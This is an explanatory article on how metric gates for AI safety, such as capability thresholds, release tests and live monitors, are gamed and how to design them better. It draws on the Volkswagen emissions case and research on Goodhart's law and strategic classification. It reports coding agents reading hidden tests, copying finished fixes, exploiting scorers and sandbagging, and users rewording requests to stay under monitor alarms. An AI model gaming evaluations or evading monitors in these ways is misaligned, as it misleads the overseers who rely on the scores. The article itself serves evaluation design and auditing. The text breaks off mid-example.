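# How Metric-Based AI Safety Gates and Monitoring Thresholds Are Gamed, and How to Build Ones That Hold

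## What a metric gate is and how its number can be moved

A metric gate is a rule that permits, stops or triggers something when a measured quantity crosses a set value. Exam pass marks and blood-alcohol limits for drivers are examples. AI developers and governments use metric gates to decide whether a company may release a model, which safeguards it must apply, and when a person should review a conversation. The measured quantity stands in for something harder to observe, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A gate fails when the measured quantity changes but what it stands for does not. Regulators in other industries met this problem long before AI developers did, and one of the best-documented cases involves car exhaust emissions.

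### The Volkswagen emissions test

To sell a new car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The application must include results from a laboratory test of the car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the body still while the wheels turn, and runs through a fixed sequence of speeds, or cycle, while instruments sample the exhaust. According to *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, the main American cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour, with frequent stops to imitate a city trip. Regulators publish the procedure so that any independent party can repeat it, which means the manufacturer also knows exactly what its car will go through.

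In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for American buyers. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company accepted that its supervisors had realised they could not build an engine that would both meet the stricter emissions limits due in 2007 and attract enough customers. Engineers working under them created a software function to beat the emissions test. People at IAV, a Volkswagen engineering contractor that made its own plea agreement, called this "cycle beating", among other names.

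Contag and colleagues examined the code in the engine's control unit to work out how the function operated. The unit normally began a drive in its low-emission mode. It then compared the distance covered with the time elapsed and checked the result against stored upper and lower bounds for up to seven test cycles. Once the drive had strayed outside every pair of bounds, the unit switched to a mode with weaker emission control. The software therefore only had to rule out a test, not identify one with certainty, and mistaking an ordinary drive for a test did no harm at certification.

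By 2012 parts were failing in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software to start in road mode and added a check of the steering wheel's angle, because drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test. Employees told regulators and customers that the update, released in about 2014, was meant to improve the cars.

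For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. One car exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported. The same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre on a dynamometer at California's test facility, below the limit of about 0.043. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the standard from the 2.0-litre engines and up to nine times from the 3.0-litre ones, with about 590,000 cars affected.

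The laboratory's readings were accurate, and the cars really were that clean for the half hour of the test. But the regulator needed to know how clean they were on the road, and inferring that from the readings meant assuming that a car behaves the same way in both places. The software made that assumption false. A car that was clean everywhere and a car that was clean only on the dynamometer would both produce a low reading, so even a more precise instrument would not have helped distinguish them.

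### The parts of a gate

A metric gate has four parts: a measured quantity, a threshold, a rule that turns the comparison of the two into a decision, and a consequence of that decision. The target property is what the gate is meant to assess. The table compares the emissions gate with an invented but typical gate for an AI model.

| | Emissions certification | Release test for an AI model (invented) |
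|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Nitrogen oxides per kilometre over the laboratory cycle | Share of hacking tasks the model completes |
| Threshold | About 0.043 grams | 20% |
| Rule | At or below the limit, the car meets the standard for a certificate | Below 20%, the developer classes the model as low-risk |
| Consequence | The manufacturer may sell the car | The developer may release the model without extra safeguards |
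| Target property | Pollution in ordinary driving | Ability to help with real attacks |

A gate's consequence deserves at least as much attention as its threshold, because the consequence determines how much anyone stands to gain by moving the number. Volkswagen's supervisors, for example, knew that they could not sell any of these cars in the United States without certificates.

The intended channel is the route by which the target property is supposed to determine the number. In a car, an engine and exhaust system that produce little nitrogen oxide on every trip will also produce little on the laboratory trip. An unintended channel is any other route by which someone or something can change the number, and the test-detecting software was one. In symbols,

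$$N = f(T, U) + \varepsilon$$

where $N$ is the number, $T$ the target property, $U$ everything else that can systematically affect the number, and $\varepsilon$ random error. A gate works to the extent that $N$ follows $T$. Volkswagen left $T$ where it was and worked on $U$.

AI gates in use in late 2026 fit the same description. Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks commit a company to stronger safeguards once evidence indicates that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability. Legal compute thresholds place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Release tests compare a model's scores with pass marks before customers get access. Live monitors track a quantity during use, such as the rate of suspicious conversations, and raise an alarm or start a review when it reaches a set value, called the monitoring threshold.

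### Gaming, improvement and error

Gaming a metric means changing its number in an unintended way rather than by changing the target property. Real improvement usually requires giving up more. For example, Audi's 3.0-litre diesels cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution, but the software injected less of it on the road than in the test. Injecting the test dose everywhere would have been a real improvement, but it would have required more frequent servicing and a bigger tank, which would have taken space from the boot.

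Some changes improve the target property and also raise the score through an unintended channel. A developer who trains a model on material close to the test items may teach it a real skill and also some of the answers, and the score alone will not show how much each contributed. A second measurement of the target property can separate the two effects, provided it does not share the first one's unintended channels. Thompson and colleagues made such a measurement for the cars by testing them on the road.

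Honest measurement error differs from gaming because it scatters results on both sides of the true value. The laboratory figures for the two Volkswagens, for example, varied by 0.006 grams per kilometre over two runs and 0.002 over three. Near a threshold, such scatter can produce a false pass (the gate opens when it should stay shut) or a false stop (the gate stays shut when it should open). Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces this error. It doesn't reduce the effect of gaming, which pushes the result the same way each time, so a car with a defeat device gives consistent results.

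Some systematic differences between a test and the world are unintentional, and these make the most plausible excuses for a discrepancy. For example, Thompson and colleagues drove their road routes with warm engines, while the laboratory cycle includes a cold start. Cold engines emit more nitrogen oxide, so this difference should have made the road figures lower. Volkswagen's employees nonetheless told California's regulators in October 2014 that driving patterns and technical issues explained the higher road figures. The company had known about the road results for about seventeen months when, at a meeting in August 2015, an employee went against his supervisors' instructions and told the regulators that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. A large discrepancy is good evidence that something is wrong with a number, but finding the cause takes further work.

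The third car in the study met the limit on four of the five routes and exceeded it by a factor of about ten on the hilly one. This may only reflect a gap in the test's coverage, since a cycle modelled on city driving reveals little about mountain roads. If the manufacturer had known about the gap and tuned the engine to exploit it, the same reading would count as gaming.

The definition does not require intent to deceive, because a misleading number does the same damage to whoever relies on it whether the engineers were hiding something or fixing another problem. From 1991 to 1995, as Contag and colleagues recount, General Motors sold Cadillacs that switched to a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, to keep the engine from stalling. Laboratories tested the cars with the air conditioning off, so they missed the extra carbon monoxide. General Motors paid an $11 million fine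 and had to recall the cars.

### Two directions of pressure

Some gates open when a number is high and others when it is low. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives older examples of both from public services. After American education policy began to judge teachers mainly by their pupils' test scores, teachers and principals in several states altered the scores to raise them. When English hospitals had to keep emergency waiting times low in the 2000s, some cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, or left patients waiting in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly.

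AI gates divide in the same way. A developer may need a high score on a test of whether its model refuses harmful requests, and a low score on a test of whether the model can carry out an attack. Most live monitors are like the gates that require a low score, because their alarms go off when a rate rises.

To push a capability score above a model's real ability, someone has to produce successes that don't come from that ability, either by getting hold of the answers or by fooling the scorer (the program, model or person that turns behaviour into a number). To push the score below the real ability, the model only has to do badly. This is called sandbagging, and either the developer or the model can be responsible. So, other things being equal, a low score is weaker evidence that an ability is absent than a high score is that it is present. A company may also have commercial reasons to want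 its model to look excellent at programming and poor at hacking, although the two draw on many of the same skills.

### Who can move the number

In the Volkswagen case, the manufacturer did the gaming and the cars carried out its instructions. AI gates have to withstand pressure from the developer, the tested model and outside users, each of which can reach different channels.

A developer controls the training data. If the data includes test questions and their answers, the model can reproduce those answers, and its score will overstate how well it handles new problems. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat this contamination as one of the main threats to the conclusions a score can support. It can happen without bad faith, because developers gather enormous quantities of training text that include published tests.

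The tested model can itself move the number, which has no counterpart in the car industry. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, on models that exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of doing the intended task. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to cheat, but nobody had to program these models to do so. A model trained to achieve high scores can come upon an unintended way to raise its score that neither its developer nor the tester knew about. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that these cases come from particular tasks and set-ups and do not show how common the behaviour is.

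Outside users can influence whatever a deployed system scores. Thomas and Uminsky describe the automatic essay graders that at least 22 American states were using when they wrote. The graders relied on features such as sentence length and vocabulary, and computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well. Some test takers also got higher marks from the software than from expert readers, possibly because they had worked memorised passages into their essays. Someone who rewords a harmful request until a live monitor's score stays below the alarm threshold is doing much the same thing, but to lower a score rather than raise it.

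### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Most writing on this subject cites Goodhart's law, but usually not in Goodhart's own words. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, proposed the idea in a discussion of monetary policy at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the bank published the papers the following year. Central banks in several countries had looked for a monetary quantity with a stable relationship to inflation and made it their target, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. In a retrospective account, *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he recalls that some weakening was to be expected after the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst in the quantities the banks had chosen. This prompted his remark, which he says he meant as a "humorous, throwaway line", that "any observed statistical regularity will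 tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

Goodhart's claim is about a statistical relationship and does not require anyone to cheat. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, made a claim about people and institutions in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. For example, altering school test scores corrupts an indicator. The indicator then damages the school if an honest teacher inherits a class with inflated scores and loses her job because the scores fall back to normal.

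The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded the popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997, when she was writing about the auditing of British universities. Thomas and Uminsky credit her with it. Ulurmak and Kurban, like many others, give her sentence as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) returns to Goodhart's own formulation, then divides the failures now named after him into four variants.

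The difference in wording matters to anyone building a gate. Strathern's sentence allows for no degrees, so taken literally it means that no gate can use a good measure, because a gate is a measure with a consequence attached. Goodhart wrote "tend to", which leaves open how far a relationship will weaken and under how much pressure. The nitrogen oxide test was a target for every company selling diesel cars in the United States, yet the third car in the West Virginia study stayed within the limit on four of five routes. One car is weak evidence, but it fits Goodhart's version better than Strathern's.

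## Mapping the routes from behaviour to the number

In a hypothetical example, a company has built a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit software. The company will let it change customers' code without a person checking each change if the agent first repairs at least 80 of 100 faulty programs. A repair counts if it passes all of that program's hidden tests. The agent scores 84. The company wants to know whether the agent can repair programs it has never seen. Whether 84 is good evidence of that depends on how the agent could have reached that score. The public SWE-bench tests of coding agents score repairs on the same principle.

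### Drawing the graph

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first can change the second. The coding gate's intended channel looks like this:

$$\text{ability} \to \text{behaviour} \to \text{records} \to \text{number} \to \text{decision}$$

The target property is the ability to repair unfamiliar programs. The behaviour is what the agent does during the test. The records are the code it submits and the full transcript of its messages, reasoning and actions. The number is 84%, and the decision is to release.

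The graph needs two more variables, the environment and the scorer. The environment is the set of files, tools and network connections that the harness (the software that runs the test) gives the agent, and it has an arrow into behaviour. The scorer, here a program that runs the hidden tests, has an arrow into the number. Both arrows are intended, because the agent has to read a faulty program to repair it and the scorer has to mark the repair as a pass or a fail.

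You can find the unintended arrows by asking, for each variable, what else could change it and who could make that change. The developer can change the agent's behaviour without changing its ability by training it on the exact repairs the test asks for. If the agent can write to the folder that holds the scorer, an arrow runs from behaviour to the scorer. If the company's staff run the whole test five times and report the best result, they add an arrow from themselves to the number. An arrow also runs from the decision back to the developer, because release brings in money, which gives the developer a reason to use the other arrows.

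A single arrow can represent both kinds of influence. The environment is supposed to affect behaviour by supplying the faulty program, but it also supplies the answers if someone leaves the hidden tests in the same folder. An outsider who posts a repair on a public website also changes the environment of any agent with internet access, even if they have never heard of the gate.

Some arrows affect the score even though nobody games them. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, points out that scores vary systematically with prompts, settings and the methods used while the model runs. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) identifies erroneous test items as another influence. If the hidden tests for six of the 100 programs reject every correct repair, an honest agent can score at most 94, and a good one may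 fall below 80.

### Separating improvement from gaming

Once the arrows are drawn, the next step is to sort the ways of raising the number into improvement and gaming. Strategic classification, the study of decision rules whose subjects know the rule and adapt to it, offers a test. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a pupil's home correlates strongly with success at school. A school could use this count to select applicants, but books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

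Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Contestant sees the rule and may then change his features, but the change subtracts from his payoff. Acceptance adds 1 to his payoff and rejection subtracts 1, so he will turn a rejection into an acceptance if the change subtracts less than 2. Jury wants to classify him correctly according to his original features.

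Jury can sometimes allow for the gaming in advance. Suppose a book costs 0.04 on this scale and Jury wants to accept families who already own at least 100. A family will buy up to 49 books, because a fiftieth would bring the total to 2. Jury therefore asks for 149. A family with 100 buys the other 49 and gets in, while a family with 99 would need 50 and doesn't bother. But this works only because Jury knows the price and the price is high enough to deter some families. A coding agent that can read the hidden tests needs almost no effort to pass another one, so even a pass mark of 100 would let through an agent that copies from them.

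Keeping the rule secret is a common alternative. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy robust, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from the decisions. According to *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), hiding a rule can even increase its errors.

The original game assumes that changing a feature never changes the truth about the person, as *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes, so it leaves out real improvement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) drop this assumption in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who hear of this will contribute more. They will also become more skilled if contributing makes people better engineers, but not if skilled people merely happen to contribute more. Both explanations fit the same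 data on past applicants.

So the test is to imagine changing the feature by hand and ask whether the target property would change with it. If it would, the change is improvement. If only the decision changes, it is gaming. For a rule $f$, Miller and colleagues measure the average improvement as

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_{\text{after adapting to } f}\right] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

where $Y$ is the target property. Practice on many kinds of faulty program would raise a coding agent's $Y$. Memorising the 100 repairs would raise its score and leave $Y$ more or less alone.

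It would be easy to conclude that a gate should use only features that cause the target property, but that would rule out nearly every capability test. A pass is an effect of ability, and changing a fail to a pass by hand makes no agent more able. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on an effect can still reward improvement if improving is part of the cheapest way to change the effect. In their model a cause $X$ raises the target $Y$, which raises a measured effect $Z$, and the rule looks only at $Z$. Take the cost of raising $X$ by $a$ and $Z$ by $b$ to be

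$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^2 - ab + 1.25\,b^2\right)$$

Raising $Z$ by 1 on its own costs 0.625. Raising it by 1 while also raising $X$ by 0.5 costs only 0.5, because each change lowers the cost of the other. Someone who gains one unit for each unit of $Z$ does best with the combined change, which raises $Y$ by 0.5. The rule has produced a real improvement, but the measured gain is twice as large.

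Whoever runs the coding gate has a good deal of control over how much effort one way of passing takes compared with another, though little over the fact that passing is an effect of ability. When the hidden tests are easy to read, reading them takes the least effort. If they are out of reach, learning to repair programs may become easier than cheating.

Past scores alone are not enough to work out which features are causes. Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure for designing rules that reward improvement could also be used to determine which of two linked variables causes the other, which observational data generally cannot settle. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which estimates underlying capabilities from leaderboard scores, similarly cautions that its model is purely observational. For the coding gate, identifying causes means changing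 one thing at a time, such as rerunning the test with the network off, and checking whether the number changes.

### When an optimiser gains from a route

A route is more worrying if something in the system gets rewarded for using it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse this with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that include an agent's decision and the utility the agent maximises. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, but they also influence the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The system could therefore gain by shifting those opinions, for instance with emotional posts that make clicks easier to predict.

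They call this an instrumental control incentive. It exists for a variable $X$ if, under every optimal way of behaving, there is some alternative action $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the agent's reward. The left-hand side is the expected reward if $X$ alone took the value that $d$ would have given it, while everything else responded to what the agent actually did. If the two sides differ, influencing $X$ is a means to reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through $X$ to the reward.

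Most coding agents learn partly by trial and error, with reward for code that passes tests. The company wants the agent to earn that reward by repairing the program. If the agent can edit the scorer, it has a second route to the reward. The gate itself may not reward the agent, but an agent that earned reward by editing scorers in training may well do it again when it finds one it can edit. The developer also optimises the number, through the training data and its choice of which results to report.

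Breaking a chain removes the incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. The model has to predict what the user would have clicked before the posts influenced him, or the recommender could again gain by changing his opinions. The equivalent in the coding gate is to keep the scorer where the agent cannot write (see the later section on keeping the agent away from answers and the scorer).

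The reverse inference fails because a chain of arrows shows only that an incentive can exist, not how strong it is or whether a particular agent responds to it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) states that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal but not its presence. The paper also distinguishes tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information that goes into it. For the coding gate, the first means editing the scorer and the second means giving it a misleading submission. Locking the scorer's files prevents only the first. An incentive also does not prove intent, because intention concerns why an agent chose its behaviour, while a control incentive concerns what an optimal agent would gain (*The Reasons that Agents Act*, 2024).

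### Five places where a shortcut can enter

The most detailed account of these routes in tests of AI agents comes from Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*. They describe a test protocol as

$$\mathcal{P} = \{E, I, S, V\}$$

where $E$ is the environment, $I$ the information flow, $S$ the scoring and $V$ the verification. Scoring awards the credit. Verification supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit in the intended way. The coding gate as described so far has no $V$, because nobody has looked at how the agent got its 84 passes.

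On this account, a score supports a claim about a capability only if the agent needs that capability to earn the score. An exposure is information or control that the test leaves within the agent's reach by mistake, and it can let the agent earn the score without the capability. Shao and colleagues sort exposures by where they enter. An answer source is a public or familiar solution. Hidden state is either material that was meant to be withheld but that the agent can read, such as test files, or a setting that reveals what the agent was supposed to infer. A generation mechanism is a regularity in how the tasks were made. Interaction feedback lets the agent reconstruct the answers from the scorer's responses. The evaluation pipeline is the system that runs and scores the submission.

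The table applies the five to the coding gate. It adds training and reporting, which happen before and after the test run.

| Route to a higher pass rate | Who can use it | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: the agent becomes better at repairing programs | Developer, through training | A similar pass rate on newly written tasks |
| Training: the training data contained the repairs | Developer, perhaps without knowing | Near-copies of the original repairs; a lower pass rate on tasks written after training |
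| Answer source: the original repair is online | Agent with internet access | Searches and downloads in the transcript; a submission that matches the published repair |
| Hidden state: the agent can open the hidden tests | Agent | Commands that read the test files; code that handles only the tested cases |
| Generation mechanism: one script planted all 100 faults | Agent or developer | Code that looks for the script's pattern; a lower pass rate once someone changes the script |
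| Interaction feedback: the scorer reports each failure and allows retries | Agent, or developer between versions | Many submissions, each adjusted to the last reported failure |
| Evaluation pipeline: the agent can edit the scorer | Agent | Edits to the scorer's files; passes that vanish when a clean copy scores the same code |
| Evaluation pipeline: the scorer accepts invalid submissions | Nobody has to do anything | Passes for empty or broken files |
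| Reporting: staff run the test several times and publish the best result | Developer | More runs in the logs than in the report |

Most of the routes in the table are either solution contamination or grader gaming. Solution contamination means solving a task with information that the test's designers did not intend to make available, as in the training, answer-source and hidden-state rows. Grader gaming means satisfying the scorer without doing the task. The transcript will not show every route, so the last column also lists reruns, fresh tasks and the developer's own logs.

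### From an open route to a misleading score

Shao and colleagues describe a failure as a chain of three steps: the protocol leaves a shortcut available (Expose), the agent uses it (Exploit), and the score then overstates the capability it was meant to measure (Mislead).

Keeping the links separate prevents some easy mistakes. In one task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, the agent had to write a fast database operation. The expected match count and checksum were in a folder it could read, but it wrote a genuine solution without using them, so there was an exposure but no exploit. In a task from another benchmark, WildClawBench, an agent read a book chapter and stopped without submitting a summary. The scorer's validity check marked the submission invalid, but the scorer still gave it full marks. The score was misleading, although the agent had exploited nothing.

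To measure the damage they use what they call the Mislead gap:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

$S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut, and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. Suppose the company reads its transcripts and finds that the agent opened the hidden tests before nine of its 84 passes. The company moves the tests out of reach and reruns those nine tasks, and the agent passes three. The corrected score is 0.78, so $G$ is 0.06. The agent had cleared the pass mark by only 0.04, so on these figures the gate gave a false pass. But two more successes among the nine would have brought the score back to the pass mark of 0.80, so the company should rerun each task several times before deciding.

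The gaps that Shao and colleagues report are much bigger, from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest is from the case of the missing summary. The smallest is from Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks, where runs that closely matched a source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. In another case, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which, and the researchers deliberately created a shortcut by listing causes before their effects. Code that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. There are only five such cases, including two that another team had published, and each was included because someone had a score to compare with. They show how large a gap can get but are little help in estimating the usual size.

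### An audit of 2,385 test runs

Shao and colleagues then looked for the chain in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. For each run they kept the task description, transcript, submission and score record, and used a filter to pick out events that might matter. A language model, by default GPT-5.5, judged each event separately. To call a score misleading, it had to identify the exposure and show both how the run engaged with it and that the affected result received credit. Further checks compared each judgement with the original records. The later section on auditing test runs explains how to do such a review well.

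Two of the cases come from SWE-bench Pro and could have happened in the coding gate. In one, an agent had to add a feature to the OpenLibrary software. It copied the public code repository, searched the history for the change that had added the feature, and submitted the files from that change. In the other, a task on the Ansible software, the agent's workspace contained both the finished repair and its hidden tests. The agent ran the tests and checked that its own files were identical to the finished ones. An ordinary score report would have listed both cases as successful software engineering.

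The headline figures are 67.0% for Frontier Science and 66.7% for AutoLab. They mean different things, and neither is a rate for agent benchmarks in general. This is easier to see when the results are grouped by how the runs entered the audit.

| Runs | Audited | Positive findings | How to read the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) | Covers only the runs that passed, out of 960 attempts |
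| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) | Counts tasks with an open route, whether or not the agent used it |
| Five sets of suspicious runs | 478 | 55 (11.5%) | Someone had already picked these runs out as suspicious |
| Nine other sets | 1,377 | 21 (1.5%) | Not marked as preselected; five of the nine had no positives |

The Frontier Science figure falls to about 34% when measured against all 960 attempts. That is still a serious failure, and it appeared at similar rates in both models tested, which suggests that the test is at fault. Across all benchmarks, 431 of 2,385 runs (18%) were positive, but more than three-quarters of those positives came from Frontier Science. Nearly nine in ten of the runs flagged as suspicious had no supported finding, which is a good reason not to treat an odd-looking transcript as proof.

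The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human reviewers on all 21 runs in one check, but in another, on 53 Frontier Science runs, it caught 29 of the 38 that had copied from a source and wrongly flagged two of the 12 that had worked the answer out. Shao and colleagues stress that 94% of its positive findings there were right, but that figure depends on copying being common. If only one run in twenty involved copying and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about four in five of its positive findings would be false. Twelve runs are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, and the rate must be far lower on some benchmarks, since the judge flagged none of the 820 runs in five of the sets.

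The rates are also specific to the agents tested, which were mostly Claude Opus 4.8 outside Frontier Science. A stronger agent may find routes that Opus 4.8 missed, and a small change to a harness can open or close a route for every agent.

### Routes that nobody drew

A map shows only the routes its maker thought of, so a gap in it is easy to mistake for safety. Everitt and colleagues' theorem can rule out an incentive only for the diagram as drawn. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that no influence runs that way, and a reader can't tell from the diagram whether its maker ruled out that route or forgot it.

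Some routes are hard to think of because the agent's work looks normal. In CoreWars, a programming contest in Terminal-Bench, an agent had to design one robust program to fight others. It noticed that the test played 100 rounds in a row against the same opponent and that some memory survived between rounds. Its program tried two stock strategies, recorded which won more often and stuck with that one. The code is sensible, and only someone who knew how the test arranged its rounds would see that it might do badly elsewhere. Shao and colleagues probed a speed test that used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed run. A program could save its answers during the warm-up and look them up during the timed run, which would look normal because programmers often save results this way.

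Asking people outside the project, or another agent, to break the test before it counts will turn up some arrows missing from the map. The company should repeat this exercise whenever it changes the tasks, the agent, the harness or the scorer. It can also take a second, independent measurement of the same ability, as the West Virginia researchers did for Volkswagen's cars. A disagreement between the two results can point to a route nobody has thought of. For example, engineers could give the coding agent faulty programs from the company's unpublished code and review the repairs by hand. If the agent passes 84% of the test but fixes only 50% of these programs, the map may be missing a route, or the programs may be harder.

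## Estimating how much pressure a metric can bear

Most useful metrics track the property they are meant to measure as long as nobody tries hard to move them. Pressure is the amount of selection or training directed at the metric. A gate that admits the top half of candidates applies little pressure. One that admits the top 1% applies more, and a developer who trains a model for weeks against the gate's scorer may apply more still. As pressure grows, some metrics only become less informative, while others begin to favour worse systems. Which of these happens depends largely on how big the metric's largest errors are and which systems produce them.

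### Four ways for a metric to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a metric $M$, and who permits anything that satisfies $M \geq c$. This is a metric gate with threshold $c$ and target property $G$. Their four variants of Goodhart's law explain four reasons why $M$ and $G$ diverge, and each needs a different remedy.

The regressional variant requires only noise. At the coding gate, where the pass mark is 80, an agent that would average 78 over many tests will sometimes score 82, so passing reflects luck as well as ability. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact metric can avoid this. It is also the easiest failure to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayes' rule. Here, the company would combine the score with what it knows about agents in general and base its decision on the resulting estimate.

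In the extremal variant, selection pushes scores out of the range in which anyone checked the metric. Suppose a developer grades medical answers with a language model, and has compared its grades with doctors' grades only on answers of 100 to 400 words. Longer answers were better in that range, so the grader learned to reward length. A gate that requires a very high grade may then admit a model that writes 3,000 words of padding. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. Either the metric relied on a simplified rule that was only ever roughly right, or the relationship between the metric and the goal changes past some point. The second is harder to foresee because data from the ordinary range doesn't show it. The remedy is to have doctors grade answers that score near the pass mark, and to send any answer outside the checked range to a person. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports this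 focus on high-scoring answers, arguing that a proxy's accuracy among the best responses matters more than its average accuracy.

In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the relationship. A company might notice that agents which write many tests of their own also repair more programs, because careful agents do both. It makes ten self-written tests a condition of release and trains its agent to write ten. The agent now writes the tests but is no more careful. The company could still have used the number of tests to choose among existing agents, because choosing would not have changed them. Before adopting such a rule, the company should train one agent to write more tests and check whether its repairs improve, which is the intervention test from the previous section.

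The adversarial variant involves someone else with their own goals. Suppose a contractor learns that a company's automated reviewer overrates long programs, and puts a component that earns it fees into its long programs only. The company's gate then selects for that component. The regulator can also create the adversary by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Similarly, if staff can release a model once they have fixed 50 flaws, they have an incentive to file 50 trivial ones. Past data offers little protection because people behave differently once the gate exists. The regulator has to take away the adversary's control over the number, make that control hard to use, or check the result with a measurement that the adversary cannot influence.

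### When the errors follow a normal distribution

The size of the regressional effect is easy to calculate. Let

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the error, and let $G$ and $\xi$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since the two have the same distribution, they contribute equally to any given score on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

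With a gate at $M \geq 3$, systems that score exactly 3 average 1.5 on $G$. The average for all admitted systems is about 1.75, because some score higher than 3. Only 1.7% of systems pass, and about one in twenty of those has a $G$ of 3 or more. The gate still helps, because the average without it would be 0 and a higher pass mark always raises the average. But to admit systems that average 3 on $G$, the regulator would need a pass mark of about 5.7, which only about three systems in 100,000 reach.

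Reducing the error is often cheaper than raising the mark. With unequal variances, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$$

If the error's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, a score of 3 corresponds to an average $G$ of 2.4 instead of 1.5.

For a gate that opens on low scores, the same effect makes low-scoring models look safer than they are, on average. If $G$ is the ability to carry out cyberattacks, models that score −3 have an average ability of −1.5. The estimate also depends on which models are being tested. If a new generation averages 2 instead of 0, a score of 0 corresponds to an average ability of 1. A correction that was right for last year's models can therefore underestimate the ability of this year's.

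### When a few errors are very large

Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) keeps the equation $M = G + \xi$ but varies the distributions. It selects the top fraction $\alpha$ of systems by $M$, then examines the average $G$ and the correlation between $G$ and $M$ within that group as $\alpha$ shrinks.

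With normal distributions, the correlation among the selected systems fades very slowly towards zero, and the average $G$ keeps rising. The result changes when $G$ has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which huge errors are rare but far more common than in a normal one. As selection tightens, the average $G$ first rises and then falls back to the average of the unselected population, so the gate ends up doing no better than picking systems at random.

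On the way there, the correlation becomes negative. When the pass mark $m$ is very high, a system can pass only with a large error, and a worse system needs a larger one. Large power-law errors also tend to overshoot by an amount proportional to their size. For a power law with exponent $\beta$, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid M \geq m,\ G = g] = m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

This falls as $g$ rises, so the worst systems to pass have the highest scores on average.

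A few large errors can ruin a gate. In an invented example, $G$ and the ordinary error are still standard normal, but one system in a hundred, regardless of ability, fools the scorer and gains 10 points.

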